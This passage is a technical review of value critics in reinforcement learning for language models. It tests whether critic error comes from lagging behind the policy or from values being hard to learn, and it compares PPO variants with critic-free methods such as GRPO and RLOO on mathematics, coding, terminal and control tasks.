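The game supplied much of the information behind these rankings. After an action such as opening a drawer, the critic could read what was inside before valuing the new situation. When Gao and colleagues removed newly revealed objects from the text, choosing by value reached only 59.1%. In a mathematics response, each new prefix contains only what the policy has written, and nothing in it confirms whether the last step was right.

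## Do critics fail because the policy moves or because the value is hard to learn?

A critic can be wrong because it lags behind the changing policy, or because the value is hard to learn even for a fixed policy. Developers need to know which source of error is larger, because the second calls for a better network, better targets or more data rather than different learning rates.

If most of a critic's error comes from lagging behind the policy, the critic should become accurate when researchers freeze the policy and keep training the critic, or when they retrain the critic after every policy update. If the value is hard to learn, the critic should stay inaccurate even then. Researchers have tried versions of both tests, nearly all on mathematics with verifiable rewards. The only evidence here from preference data is the work on value models that never update, described near the end.

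### Freezing the policy

*TPPO* tested whether a critic's prediction moves in the right direction as a response goes on. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At five checkpoints, from step 100 to step 500, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts. At nine points in each response, 128 new continuations gave an estimate of the true value. *TPPO* then checked whether the critic's prediction rose and fell with this estimate between neighboring points.

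The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing. This decline could have happened because the critic fell further behind the changing policy, but critics trained for a frozen policy also did little better than chance.

| Critic trained for a frozen policy | Right direction, all nonzero changes | Right direction, changes above one standard error |
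|---|---|---|
| Standard critic, squared error | 50.5% (49.2–51.8) | 51.2% (49.6–52.7) |
| Standard critic, cross-entropy | 50.7% (49.3–52.1) | 51.1% (49.5–52.7) |
| Cumulative log-odds critic | 52.7% (51.7–53.8) | 53.9% (52.6–55.3) |

The standard critic had nothing to lag behind and still could not tell a rise from a fall.

Noise in the sampled values can't explain this result. Near a value of 0.5, an estimate from 128 continuations has a standard error of 0.044, and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 0.063, so a true rise of 0.03 would look like a fall about a third of the time. But at step 100, about 60% of the nonzero changes were larger than one standard error, compared with the 32% expected from noise alone. If the true changes roughly follow a bell curve, a perfect critic would have matched the measured direction about 82% of the time.

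Noise also pulls the accuracy toward 50%, so it can't explain an accuracy of 45.91%. One possible cause is that the critic's predictions slope slightly downward over a response. On a problem that the policy usually solves, the true value tends to rise a little at most steps and fall sharply at a few. A critic with a downward slope would get most of these directions wrong, and its accuracy would fall as the policy learned to solve more problems. *Unlocking the Critic* found a related bias in its own critic, which gave longer responses lower scores even when the problem and the outcome were the same. The decline in accuracy may therefore have little to do with lag.

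### Adding up log-odds

The third critic in the table comes from applying Bayes' rule to a response. With a reward of 0 or 1, the value of a prefix is the probability of success, and each new token is evidence about whether the response will succeed. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the next token among continuations that succeed, and $p_0$ its probability among those that fail. If the current value is $V$, the value after the token is

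$$V' = \frac{V p_1}{V p_1 + (1-V)\,p_0}.$$

Dividing by $1-V'$ and taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

$$\log\frac{V'}{1-V'} = \log\frac{V}{1-V} + \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

In the first example in this report, the policy picked token A with probability 0.75 and succeeded 60% of the time after it. The value before the choice was 0.5. Token A therefore appears in 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90% of successful continuations and 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 60% of failed ones. Choosing token A multiplies the odds of success by 90/60 = 1.5, which raises them from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 0.6.

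The cumulative critic has the same form. Its network produces one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ per token, and the prediction is

$$V_\phi(s_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The critic trains on the final reward with cross-entropy. For a response of $T$ tokens, the gradient of the loss with respect to the number at token $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\left(V_\phi(s_t)-R\right),$$

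so each number learns from the errors of all the predictions that include it.

A standard critic could represent exactly the same values as the cumulative form, so Bayes' rule does not show that a standard critic lacks capacity. The cumulative form changes what is easy to learn. An output of zero leaves the prediction unchanged, and one large output shifts every later prediction, whereas a standard critic has to produce the new level again at every later token.

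The critic's outputs need not equal the true log-ratios, and the first one clearly doesn't equal the true starting value. *TPPO* reports that the first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, which means the critic predicted a success rate of about 49% for almost every prompt, easy or hard. Later outputs were smaller still, so it usually takes hundreds of tokens for the critic's predictions to reflect that a problem is hard. Some of the predicted changes must therefore come from this slow adjustment rather than from the latest step. Using a separate output layer for the first token produced more varied starting values but made training less stable.

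### Why did a small gain in direction come with a large gain in score?

The new critic got the direction right only about two percentage points more often, but the policies trained with it improved much more. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the cumulative critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
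| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4% | not tested | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0% | not tested | 64.1% |

On scientific and general coding tasks, where rewards came from running the code, the average gain was 7 points. The largest gain was on LiveCodeBench, where ordinary PPO scored 57.6% and the new version scored 73.1%. The model had scored 61.9% before any reinforcement learning, so part of that gain came from avoiding the drop in score that ordinary PPO caused.

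Better credit for individual steps probably doesn't explain most of these gains. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so errors in direction only add noise, apart from the effects of clipping and reused batches. The loss function also had an effect that direction accuracy doesn't measure. Training the standard critic with cross-entropy didn't change its direction accuracy in the frozen test, but it improved the policy in full training. The cumulative critic did badly when trained with squared error.

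*TPPO* also reports that from step 200 on, the new critic's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. Most of this difference probably comes from the way the metric treats ties. If all 128 continuations from a point have the same outcome as the original response, the reference advantage is exactly zero, and the metric counts any other prediction as wrong. Such points were more common under PPO's policy. The number of intervals with no measured change gives a rough idea of how many there were:

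| Training step | PPO's extra share of intervals with no measured change | Reported gain in advantage signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 13.8 points | 15.3 points |
| 300 | 14.8 points | 16.6 points |
| 400 | 19.8 points | 19.9 points |
| 500 | 19.0 points | 19.4 points |

The columns nearly match, so the metric mostly shows that more of PPO's responses were already bound to succeed or fail. This fits the study's observation that PPO's policy lost its randomness faster and had larger gradients. The new critic may have helped mainly by keeping training stable and the policy varied.

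### Larger critics for one fixed policy

If the value is hard to learn, a larger network might help. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested this without policy movement by freezing Qwen3-8B-Base and training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. They tuned the learning rate and training length for each size and repeated every setup with ten random seeds. They tested the critics on 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations from each prefix.

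Critics of all sizes ended with similar errors, and at every size the error varied sharply between seeds. In one comparison, the standard critic had a mean squared error of 0.067. Sampling noise from 16 continuations accounts for at most 0.016 of this, so the critic itself was typically off by at least 0.22, and none of that error came from the critic lagging behind the policy.

Shan and colleagues explain the result with complexity theory. A standard critic reads the prefix and makes its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps can build on one another. Such networks can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which most researchers believe is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the problem's size. Earlier theoretical work constructed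 decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in P. If the two classes differ, no fixed-depth network can represent all those values, however many parameters it has.

Suppose a prompt sets out a long chain of calculations, and the reward is 1 if the result is even. A policy that carries out every step correctly can't change the result, so the value is already 0 or 1 at the prompt. The critic would have to do the whole calculation in a single pass to predict that value.

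This worst-case result shows that some tasks have values no standard critic can compute exactly, but it doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems are among them. A critic can also be useful without exact values. The theory also doesn't predict that a 14-billion-parameter critic should do no better than one with 0.6 billion, because a deeper network can follow a longer chain of calculations, even if some chains remain too long for it. Kazemnejad and colleagues, and later Liang and colleagues, found that critics' errors grew toward the end of a response. If missing computation were the main problem, values should be easier to predict there, because the policy has already written out most of the work.

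The variation between seeds suggests that optimization also plays a part. Limited data may be another cause, since even 200 training steps supplied only about 200,000 outcomes. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) suggests a problem with the network's design, in which a standard critic's internal representation and training target don't match how the policy uses earlier parts of its text. In its experiment, a standard critic had negative explained variance, and the policy stopped improving.

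### Critics that reason before they answer

Shan and colleagues built a critic that can do more computation. Their method, GenAC, uses a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, writes its reasoning, and then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. It makes one prediction for each segment of about 120 tokens. In the prompt, they also give the critic the policy's size and recent average reward, and tell it to judge the policy's ability from the partial solution.

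The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, where $R$ is the outcome of the response and $\hat v$ is the critic's score divided by 10. Maximizing this reward minimizes squared error, so the best prediction is again the true value.

Unlike the standard critics, these became more accurate as they got larger and varied little between seeds. The table below gives the mean squared error for the frozen policy, with and without the extra information about that policy.

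| Critic | With information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, not trained for the task | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, not trained for the task | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Reinforcement learning made the largest difference after the first stage, and a critic that skipped the imitation stage reached 0.056. Even GPT-5 predicted poorly, which fits the idea that a critic must estimate how often this particular policy will succeed as well as judge the mathematics.

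Shan and colleagues intended the information about the policy to keep the critic up to date during training, but this test can't show whether it does. The policy was frozen, so its size and average reward never changed, and a trained critic could have learned both without being given them. To find out, researchers would have to remove the information while the policy was changing.

The reasoning critic was also better at choosing among possible next segments. It picked the better of two 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard critic. With eight candidates, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the standard critic and the 12.5% expected by chance.

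The policy performed only slightly better with GenAC. One GenAC run averaged 51.9% across six mathematics tests. Three runs of PPO with a pretrained standard critic averaged 50.9%, with the best at 51.2%, and three GRPO runs averaged 50.0%. GenAC needed about twice as much computation as the standard version of PPO.

On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the standard PPO run in this study raised Qwen3-8B-Base to 87.5%. In the study of the cumulative critic, the same base model reached 78.8% with standard PPO and 85.4% with the new critic. The comparison is rough because the training data and test settings differed, but it suggests that much of the cumulative critic's lead came from fixing a weak PPO run, and that a standard critic can do about as well in a better run.

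### Pairs of small critics

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that critic size affects the policy's performance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with pairs of critics and averaged each pair's predictions. The policy's best score on MATH-500 rose steadily as they increased the critics from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single critic failed at 1.7 billion parameters but worked at 4 billion.

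These findings don't directly contradict those of Shan and colleagues, who measured prediction error for a frozen policy. A larger critic could adapt better during training, or have a similar average error but make fewer harmful mistakes. Chance may also have affected the trend, and Liu and colleagues say their conclusions need testing with more random seeds.

Their attempt to combine two small critics also shows what kind of error the critics make. If two critics have equally large errors with a correlation of $c$, averaging their predictions multiplies the mean squared error by $(1+c)/2$, which halves it when the errors are independent and leaves it unchanged when they are identical. At first, both critics were initialized from the same pretrained model and trained on the same responses. Their predictions were nearly identical, so averaging helped little.

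Liu and colleagues then gave each critic half of the responses to every prompt. The critics' predictions diverged, and their average guided the policy better. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could now train the 14-billion-parameter policy. The full method scored about three points higher than GRPO, although it also used disagreement between the critics to exclude some tokens from parts of the policy's loss. The benefit of splitting the data suggests that critics partly fit chance features of the responses they are trained on. This problem comes from learning from limited data and would occur even if the policy were frozen.

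### Retraining the critic at every step

The other test of lag is to train a new critic for each version of the policy. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this for three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They saved about 247 checkpoints of each model during GRPO training on mathematics and estimated success rates from ten responses per prompt. At each checkpoint, they trained one critic starting from the previous checkpoint's version and another from scratch. Both critics predicted success only from the prompt, so the experiment didn't test value estimates at steps within a response.

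The ranges below cover the three models.

| Measure | Critic updated continuously | Critic retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a solved prompt above an unsolved one, first pass through the data | 64–73% | 69–77% |
| Same measure, whole run | 83–90% | 70–76% |
| Identifies which of two checkpoints does better on a prompt | 55–68% | 79–88% |
| Mean squared error | 0.098–0.140 | 0.144–0.213 |

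The third row is the best evidence here that a moving policy makes the critic's predictions worse. The retrained critic was much better at tracking changes in the policy's ability than the continuously updated one. A simple delay would not produce this result, because if a policy improves steadily, a critic that is always ten steps behind still makes predictions that rise in the right order. The continuously updated critic must also have made errors that varied from step to step, perhaps because it fitted each new batch too closely.

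Retraining raised the critic's overall squared error for all three models, though only slightly for one. Over the whole run, it also made the critic worse at separating easy prompts from hard ones. A new critic has no lag from earlier policies, but it also lacks what the old one learned from earlier data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lag.

Much of what the continuously updated critic had learned was specific to its training prompts. On prompts it had never seen, it ranked solved ones above unsolved ones only 51–56% of the time, close to chance. It had apparently memorized which training problems were hard, which helps only when the same prompts return.

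Zhang and colleagues propose a model, V0, that doesn't need new training when the policy changes. It reads 256 prompts the current policy has tried, each marked as a success or failure, and predicts the policy's success rate on a new prompt. On prompts excluded from training, it ranked solved prompts above unsolved ones 69–71% of the time, and it ordered checkpoints correctly 80–90% of the time. This is better evidence for conditioning a critic on the policy than the GenAC ablation, because here the policy did change.

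### A critic that never updates

Lag should do the most harm when the critic is frozen, because the critic can't update as the policy changes. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on preference data containing responses from several language models, then froze it while the policy learned. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), also gives the value model a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, which provides some information about the current policy.

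DVPO uses the value model's prediction directly as the advantage, with no observed reward, so the prediction's full error enters the policy update. Even so, the policies did at least as well as those trained with PPO. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 39.2 with DVPO and 36.3 with PPO, and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 24.7 and 19.4. A fine-tuned version of the Llama 3 8B base model scored almost the same with both methods, at 11.8 and 11.7.

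These results make it unlikely that lag always ruins training, but they don't show that a critic will keep working however far the policy moves. Reinforcement learning used only about 10,000 prompts, so the policy may not have moved far. Huang and colleagues warn that a fixed critic may fail if the policy changes a lot, and suggest refreshing it from time to time.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. They argue that training a critic online adds nothing, because a reward model and a value model trained on the same preferences contain the same information. But the preference data cannot show how well a future policy will finish an answer. Their proof assumes that the frozen model stays close to the current policy's true values, even though that is what is in question.

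They also report that their value model was more accurate than a PPO critic on held-out preference data (68.1% against 60.6% for Llama 3 8B). The responses in that test did not come from the PPO policy, and a critic isn't trained to be accurate on text that its policy wouldn't write. The test therefore measures how well the models judge responses in general, rather than whether the critic lags behind its policy.

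*Unlocking the Critic* compared critics saved at different times in one PPO run on mathematics. On responses the policy wrote between steps 100 and 200, a critic saved at step 200 ranked correct responses above incorrect ones 91% of the time. A critic saved at step 800 did so 94% of the time, although it had since trained on much later policies. The extra 600 steps of training improved its accuracy more than the mismatch with the earlier policy reduced it. However, the critics were scoring whole responses, where the policy has little or nothing left to write, so a mismatch could have little effect.

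The study also found that large policy updates could make training unstable whether or not the critic kept learning. With 2 to 16 updates per batch, the policy's randomness either collapsed or kept growing, both in ordinary PPO and in runs with a frozen critic. Using one update per batch stabilized both kinds of run. Some failures that developers blame on the critic may therefore come from the policy update.

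### How much of the error is lag?

The frozen-policy test allows a rough estimate of how much lag contributes to the critic's errors on changes within a response. With the policy frozen, and therefore no lag, the standard critic scored 50.5%, more than 30 points below the roughly 82% that a perfect critic would have scored in the check with 128 continuations. At the end of joint training, accuracy was another 4.6 points lower. Even if lag caused all of that further drop, it would account for only about an eighth of the total shortfall. This assumes that a critic for the final policy would also score about 50.5% if that policy were frozen.

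The one-number model of lag gives another estimate for the overall level of the predictions. In the experiments with the cumulative critic, ordinary PPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by about 0.14. If the true value rises by that much over 500 updates, it rises by about 0.0003 per update, and a critic that closes 1% of the gap per update would lag by 0.03. The standard critics that Shan and colleagues trained for a frozen policy were typically off by at least 0.22. A critic would lag by that much only if it closed about 0.13% of the gap per update.

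Both estimates suggest that, in mathematics with verifiable rewards, the larger problem is that the value is hard to learn. But an average can hide faster changes on some problems. When a policy learns a new method, its chance of success on certain problems may jump within a few updates, and the critic will be badly out of date on those problems. The checkpoint comparisons by Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary critics have trouble following such changes.

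Lag could be measured directly by freezing the policy late in its run, training the critic further, and comparing the critic's error before and after, but none of these studies did this. There is even less evidence for rewards based on preferences, because Huang and colleagues did not compare either critic with sampled values for the current policy.

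## What replaces the critic in group-relative methods, and do policies do better without one?

Group-relative methods replace the critic's prediction with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. With verifiable rewards, this works about as well as PPO with a well-trained critic when training batches are large, but less well when they are small. The few direct comparisons on preference rewards favor methods without a critic, but at least one of them gave the critic little chance to learn.

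### Comparing responses to one prompt

Let the policy write $K$ responses to a prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) judges each response against the average reward of the other $K-1$, its siblings. GRPO uses the average $\bar R$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

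Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage.

Suppose one of four responses succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three responses from each response's own reward. The successful response therefore gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failed response gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The mean reward of the group is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43.

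| Method | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| Group mean, no division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The first two rows differ only by a constant factor. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that including a response's own reward in the mean multiplies every RLOO advantage by $(K-1)/K$, which is three quarters here. AdamW largely cancels this factor, so the choice between the two baselines hardly matters. RLOO's baseline uses only the other responses' rewards, which don't depend on the tokens in the response being scored, so the baseline proof applies and RLOO's average update is the true policy gradient.

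GRPO removes the critic, but it can use any score as the reward, including a reward model's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as a method that needs no estimated reward model, which is true when an automatic check supplies the reward.

### What the group mean measures

The average reward of the other $K-1$ responses to a prompt is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value. If the policy succeeds half the time, the estimate's standard error is 0.29 with four responses per prompt, 0.19 with eight and 0.13 with sixteen.

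This estimate can't become outdated the way a critic can. The same policy generated the response and the others in its group, so their average reward reflects that policy even if training has since updated it. The next time the prompt is used, the average is computed from new responses.

Developers who want a baseline without a critic or a group can reuse old rewards, but the baseline then lags behind the policy again. *SPO++* (2026) lists one method that carries evidence about each prompt from one visit to the next. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards, sampling one response per prompt and using the average of that prompt's last eight rewards as the baseline. The policy solved 79.8% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 97.3% for their method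 with a critic. The eight rewards come from eight separate visits to the prompt, so most of them were earned by much older policies.

The group mean doesn't measure how a response is going partway through. If a response contains a good step followed by a fatal mistake, all their tokens get the same negative advantage. This adds noise but no bias. Good steps occur more often in successful responses than in failed ones, so over many responses they still gain probability. PPO at $\lambda = 1$ also uses the final reward at every token. It differs from RLOO only in its baseline, so before clipping the two have the same average update.

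At the first token, a perfect critic would be only slightly better than the group average as a baseline. If the success rate is $p$, an RLOO advantage computed from $K$ responses has variance $p(1-p)\,K/(K-1)$, and a perfect critic would lower this to the minimum, $p(1-p)$. With sixteen responses, the RLOO variance is 7% above that minimum. A critic can help more later in the response. Suppose again that the chance of success starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.9 or 0.1 after one decisive step. For tokens after that step, a perfect critic would reduce the average squared advantage by 64%, from 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 to 0.09 with the true value. Real critics track such changes poorly, which may be why PPO and GRPO so often end up with similar scores.

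### Faults of group comparison

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy maximizes. For a prompt with success rate $p$, subtracting the mean gives an average update proportional to $\nabla p$. In a large group with rewards of 0 or 1, the division turns this into

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

The policy then maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%. A developer may want this emphasis on hard prompts. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes it by leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

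With verifiable rewards, dividing by the standard deviation causes limited distortion. Wei and colleagues note that a group of up to sixteen responses with mixed outcomes has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, and it can't exceed 0.5, so the division multiplies advantages by between 2 and about 4. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. In their simulated pendulum task with 25 actions per episode, the 95th percentile of group standard deviations was 22 times the 5th percentile early in training and 657 times by the end. The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation fell behind the one that doesn't.

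With two responses per prompt, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 whether the reward model's scores are 2.00 and 2.01 or −3 and 3. A score difference that is mostly noise in the reward model therefore moves the policy as much as a clear preference does.

Groups with equal rewards have the opposite problem, since all their advantages are zero. This is common with verifiable rewards. If the policy succeeds on 1% of attempts, 85% of groups of sixteen contain no success. If it succeeds on 99%, the same share contain no failure. These groups don't bias the update, but the computation used to generate them is wasted. Wei and colleagues leave them out of the loss, while the training recipe they adapted for terminal tasks samples replacements. DAPO also resamples, which probably explains why it generated twice as many tokens as VAPO in one of the comparisons by Liang and colleagues. Training with a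 critic would not gain much more from such prompts, because a failure where the critic predicts 0.01 has an advantage of only −0.01, but PPO needs only one response per prompt instead of sixteen.

The third fault is delay, because a group can't enter training until its slowest response is finished. If one response in a hundred takes ten times as long as the rest, about 15% of groups of sixteen contain a slow response, and the finished responses in those groups have to wait for it. In synchronous training the whole batch waits anyway, but in asynchronous training the policy keeps changing during the wait, so, as Hou and colleagues argue, grouping makes the data older than necessary. Some settings don't allow groups, such as when a live user reacts to a single response.

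### The case against critics in RLHF

Kool, van Hoof and Welling described the leave-one-out estimator (RLOO) in 2019, in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to RLHF in February 2024, in *Back to Basics*. They argued that many of PPO's components are unnecessary in RLHF, where training starts from a capable pretrained model, and reported that simpler REINFORCE-style methods performed better. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO the same month in *DeepSeekMath*, a study of mathematical reasoning. *RePO* (2025) credits both methods with lower memory use, RLOO with better performance, and GRPO with better mathematical reasoning.

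Removing the critic saves a lot of memory because the critic is usually about as big as the policy. The critic also needs its own gradients and optimizer state, a good initialization, a learning rate and a choice of $\lambda$. In place of these, RLOO needs only a group size. It also avoids the early period in which an untrained critic pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Some of the early comparisons put critics at a disadvantage, though. Venkatraman and colleagues observe that several studies, including the one by Ahmadian and colleagues, compared $\lambda = 1$ only with values so low that the final reward kept little weight over the response lengths involved. DeepSeek-R1's comparison of 0.95 with 1 had the same problem. In an experiment on reasoning puzzles with verifiable rewards, Venkatraman and colleagues clearly improved the policy by lowering the actor's $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888.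 This value keeps about 40% of the weight on the final reward over 8,192 tokens, but it lies in a range that a search over round numbers would miss.

The more recent *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) also found that GRPO did best overall, compared with PPO and with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of responses. The study trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on about 7,500 real user requests, with responses scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning. The chat test compares replies with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a scale from −100 to 100, and the instruction test, IFEval, checks constraints such as avoiding commas.

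| Training | Chat, without reasoning | Chat, with reasoning | Instructions, without reasoning | Instructions, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | −63.3 | −61.3 | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| PPO | −51.8 | −51.4 | 42.0 | 43.4 |
| GRPO | −34.4 | −27.1 | 36.8 | 36.4 |

GRPO improved the chat score about three times as much as PPO did, but it also weakened the policy's ability to follow exact instructions more. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that can't reliably score how well responses follow such instructions. GRPO seems to have optimized the reward model's score further than PPO did, which would explain both results.

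The comparison doesn't show what a good critic would have done. Training lasted only 120 steps, and the listed settings include no critic pretraining, so a critic that started badly may have spent much of the run recovering. The learning rates of $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $10^{-5}$ for the critic match the defaults that Qi and colleagues report for the software library both groups used. The result is still relevant to a developer who doesn't want to tune a critic, since GRPO worked without that effort.

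### Control tasks

Results differ in simulated control. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several other critic-free baselines on five standard tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk, using rewards supplied by the simulator. Over ten runs per setting, PPO with its learned critic clearly beat every critic-free version on every task except CartPole, the pole-balancing task, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated. GRPO did about as well as subtracting the batch average.

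In HalfCheetah, a running task, none of the critic-free methods learned anything with $\gamma = 1$. The other four tasks can end early, so good and bad episodes differ clearly, but every HalfCheetah episode runs to its full length. De Oliveira and colleagues think this dilutes the learning signal over the whole episode.

This is weak evidence about language models. Each group consisted of episodes that happened to run in parallel rather than repeated attempts from the same starting point, so the comparisons were partly between unrelated situations. Smaller groups worked better than larger ones, which fits that explanation. Rewards arrived throughout each episode, but GRPO gave every action the same advantage, so actions got credit for rewards earned before them. PPO also updated every 128 steps, while the critic-free methods waited for episodes to end. In a million total steps across eight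 parallel copies of HalfCheetah, whose episodes last 1,000 steps, PPO got almost 1,000 rounds of updates and the others got about 125.

Wei and colleagues removed these differences by giving the reward only at the end of an episode, forming groups of sixteen from the same starting state and using the same number of updates for both methods. PPO still led in most settings when batches were small, but at the largest batch sizes GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. PPO kept its lead only in HalfCheetah with longer episodes and little bootstrapping.

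### Batch size and the critic's bias

Wei and colleagues explain the change with two properties of a method's gradient estimate. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average direction and the true policy gradient. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single response's estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

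$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}} .$$

More responses reduce the noise term but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 500$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. With 1,000 responses, the expected cosine is 0.73 for PPO's update and 0.58 for GRPO's. With 20,000 responses, it is 0.89 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 5,900 responses.

In HalfCheetah, Wei and colleagues measured the alignment and noise scale of PPO and GRPO against a reference gradient from about two million episodes. PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 on, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. When PPO relied heavily on bootstrapping, its alignment got worse as training went on. This decline is direct evidence that critic error can increasingly misdirect the policy update, although it doesn't separate the critic's lag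 from its remaining error. The networks were tiny, and the reward came from a simulator.

They then used verifiable rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter one on Linux terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$. The final reward has a weight of 14% in the first token's advantage with $\alpha = 0.5$, and almost none with $\alpha = 0.1$. The scores are test averages in percent.

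| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 46.9 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | not tested |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | not tested |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | not tested |

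The two PPO columns for mathematics show versions that differ only in how much the policy's advantages depend on the critic. The versions perform equally well with 64 responses, but with 1,024 the one that bootstraps more is almost two points behind. The extra data removed much of the noise, so the critic's bias is the likely reason for the gap. Few other experiments on language models show the effect of that bias so clearly.

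GRPO's poor results with the smallest batches also have a simple cause. With four responses per update, Wei and colleagues had to use groups of two, so each response's baseline came from only one other response to the same problem. PPO could use the four responses on four different problems. *Turn-PPO* reports the same contrast for multi-turn agents, where GRPO gains from more responses per prompt and PPO from more varied prompts.

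Batch size also determines which method needs less computation. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, but several runs could share the same pretrained critic. At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so small differences there could be due to chance.

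All of these critics received information that the policy did not, such as a reference solution or the tests used for grading. Wei and colleagues measured how much this helped in mathematics. By the last token of a response, the critic with the extra information explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic, but the policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.3 points of each other.

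### Giving the critic more information

Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral found larger benefits from giving the critic extra information. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of reasoning task with verifiable rewards. They compared a group mean, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic, which reads information hidden from the policy. Lambda was 1 for both actor and critic, so before clipping the three methods differed only in how noisy their updates were.

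| Task | Extra information | Ordinary critic against group mean | Privileged critic against group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed short puzzles | Correct answer | Better | Better |
| Predicting a program's input or output | Three sibling responses and their rewards | Slightly worse | Better |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Solved grid | Worse | Better |

In Sudoku, an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to predict the reward, because whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution depends on the cells that remain empty. A critic that is also given the solved grid only has to compare it with the half-filled one.

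In theory, a perfect critic would gain nothing from this extra information. The prompt already determines the correct answer, and once the prompt and the policy are fixed, siblings add nothing more about the response. A real critic gains because the answer saves it a difficult computation and the siblings show how well the current policy does on this prompt. Because the information from siblings is always up to date, it could also reduce the harm from lag, though Venkatraman and colleagues didn't measure this.

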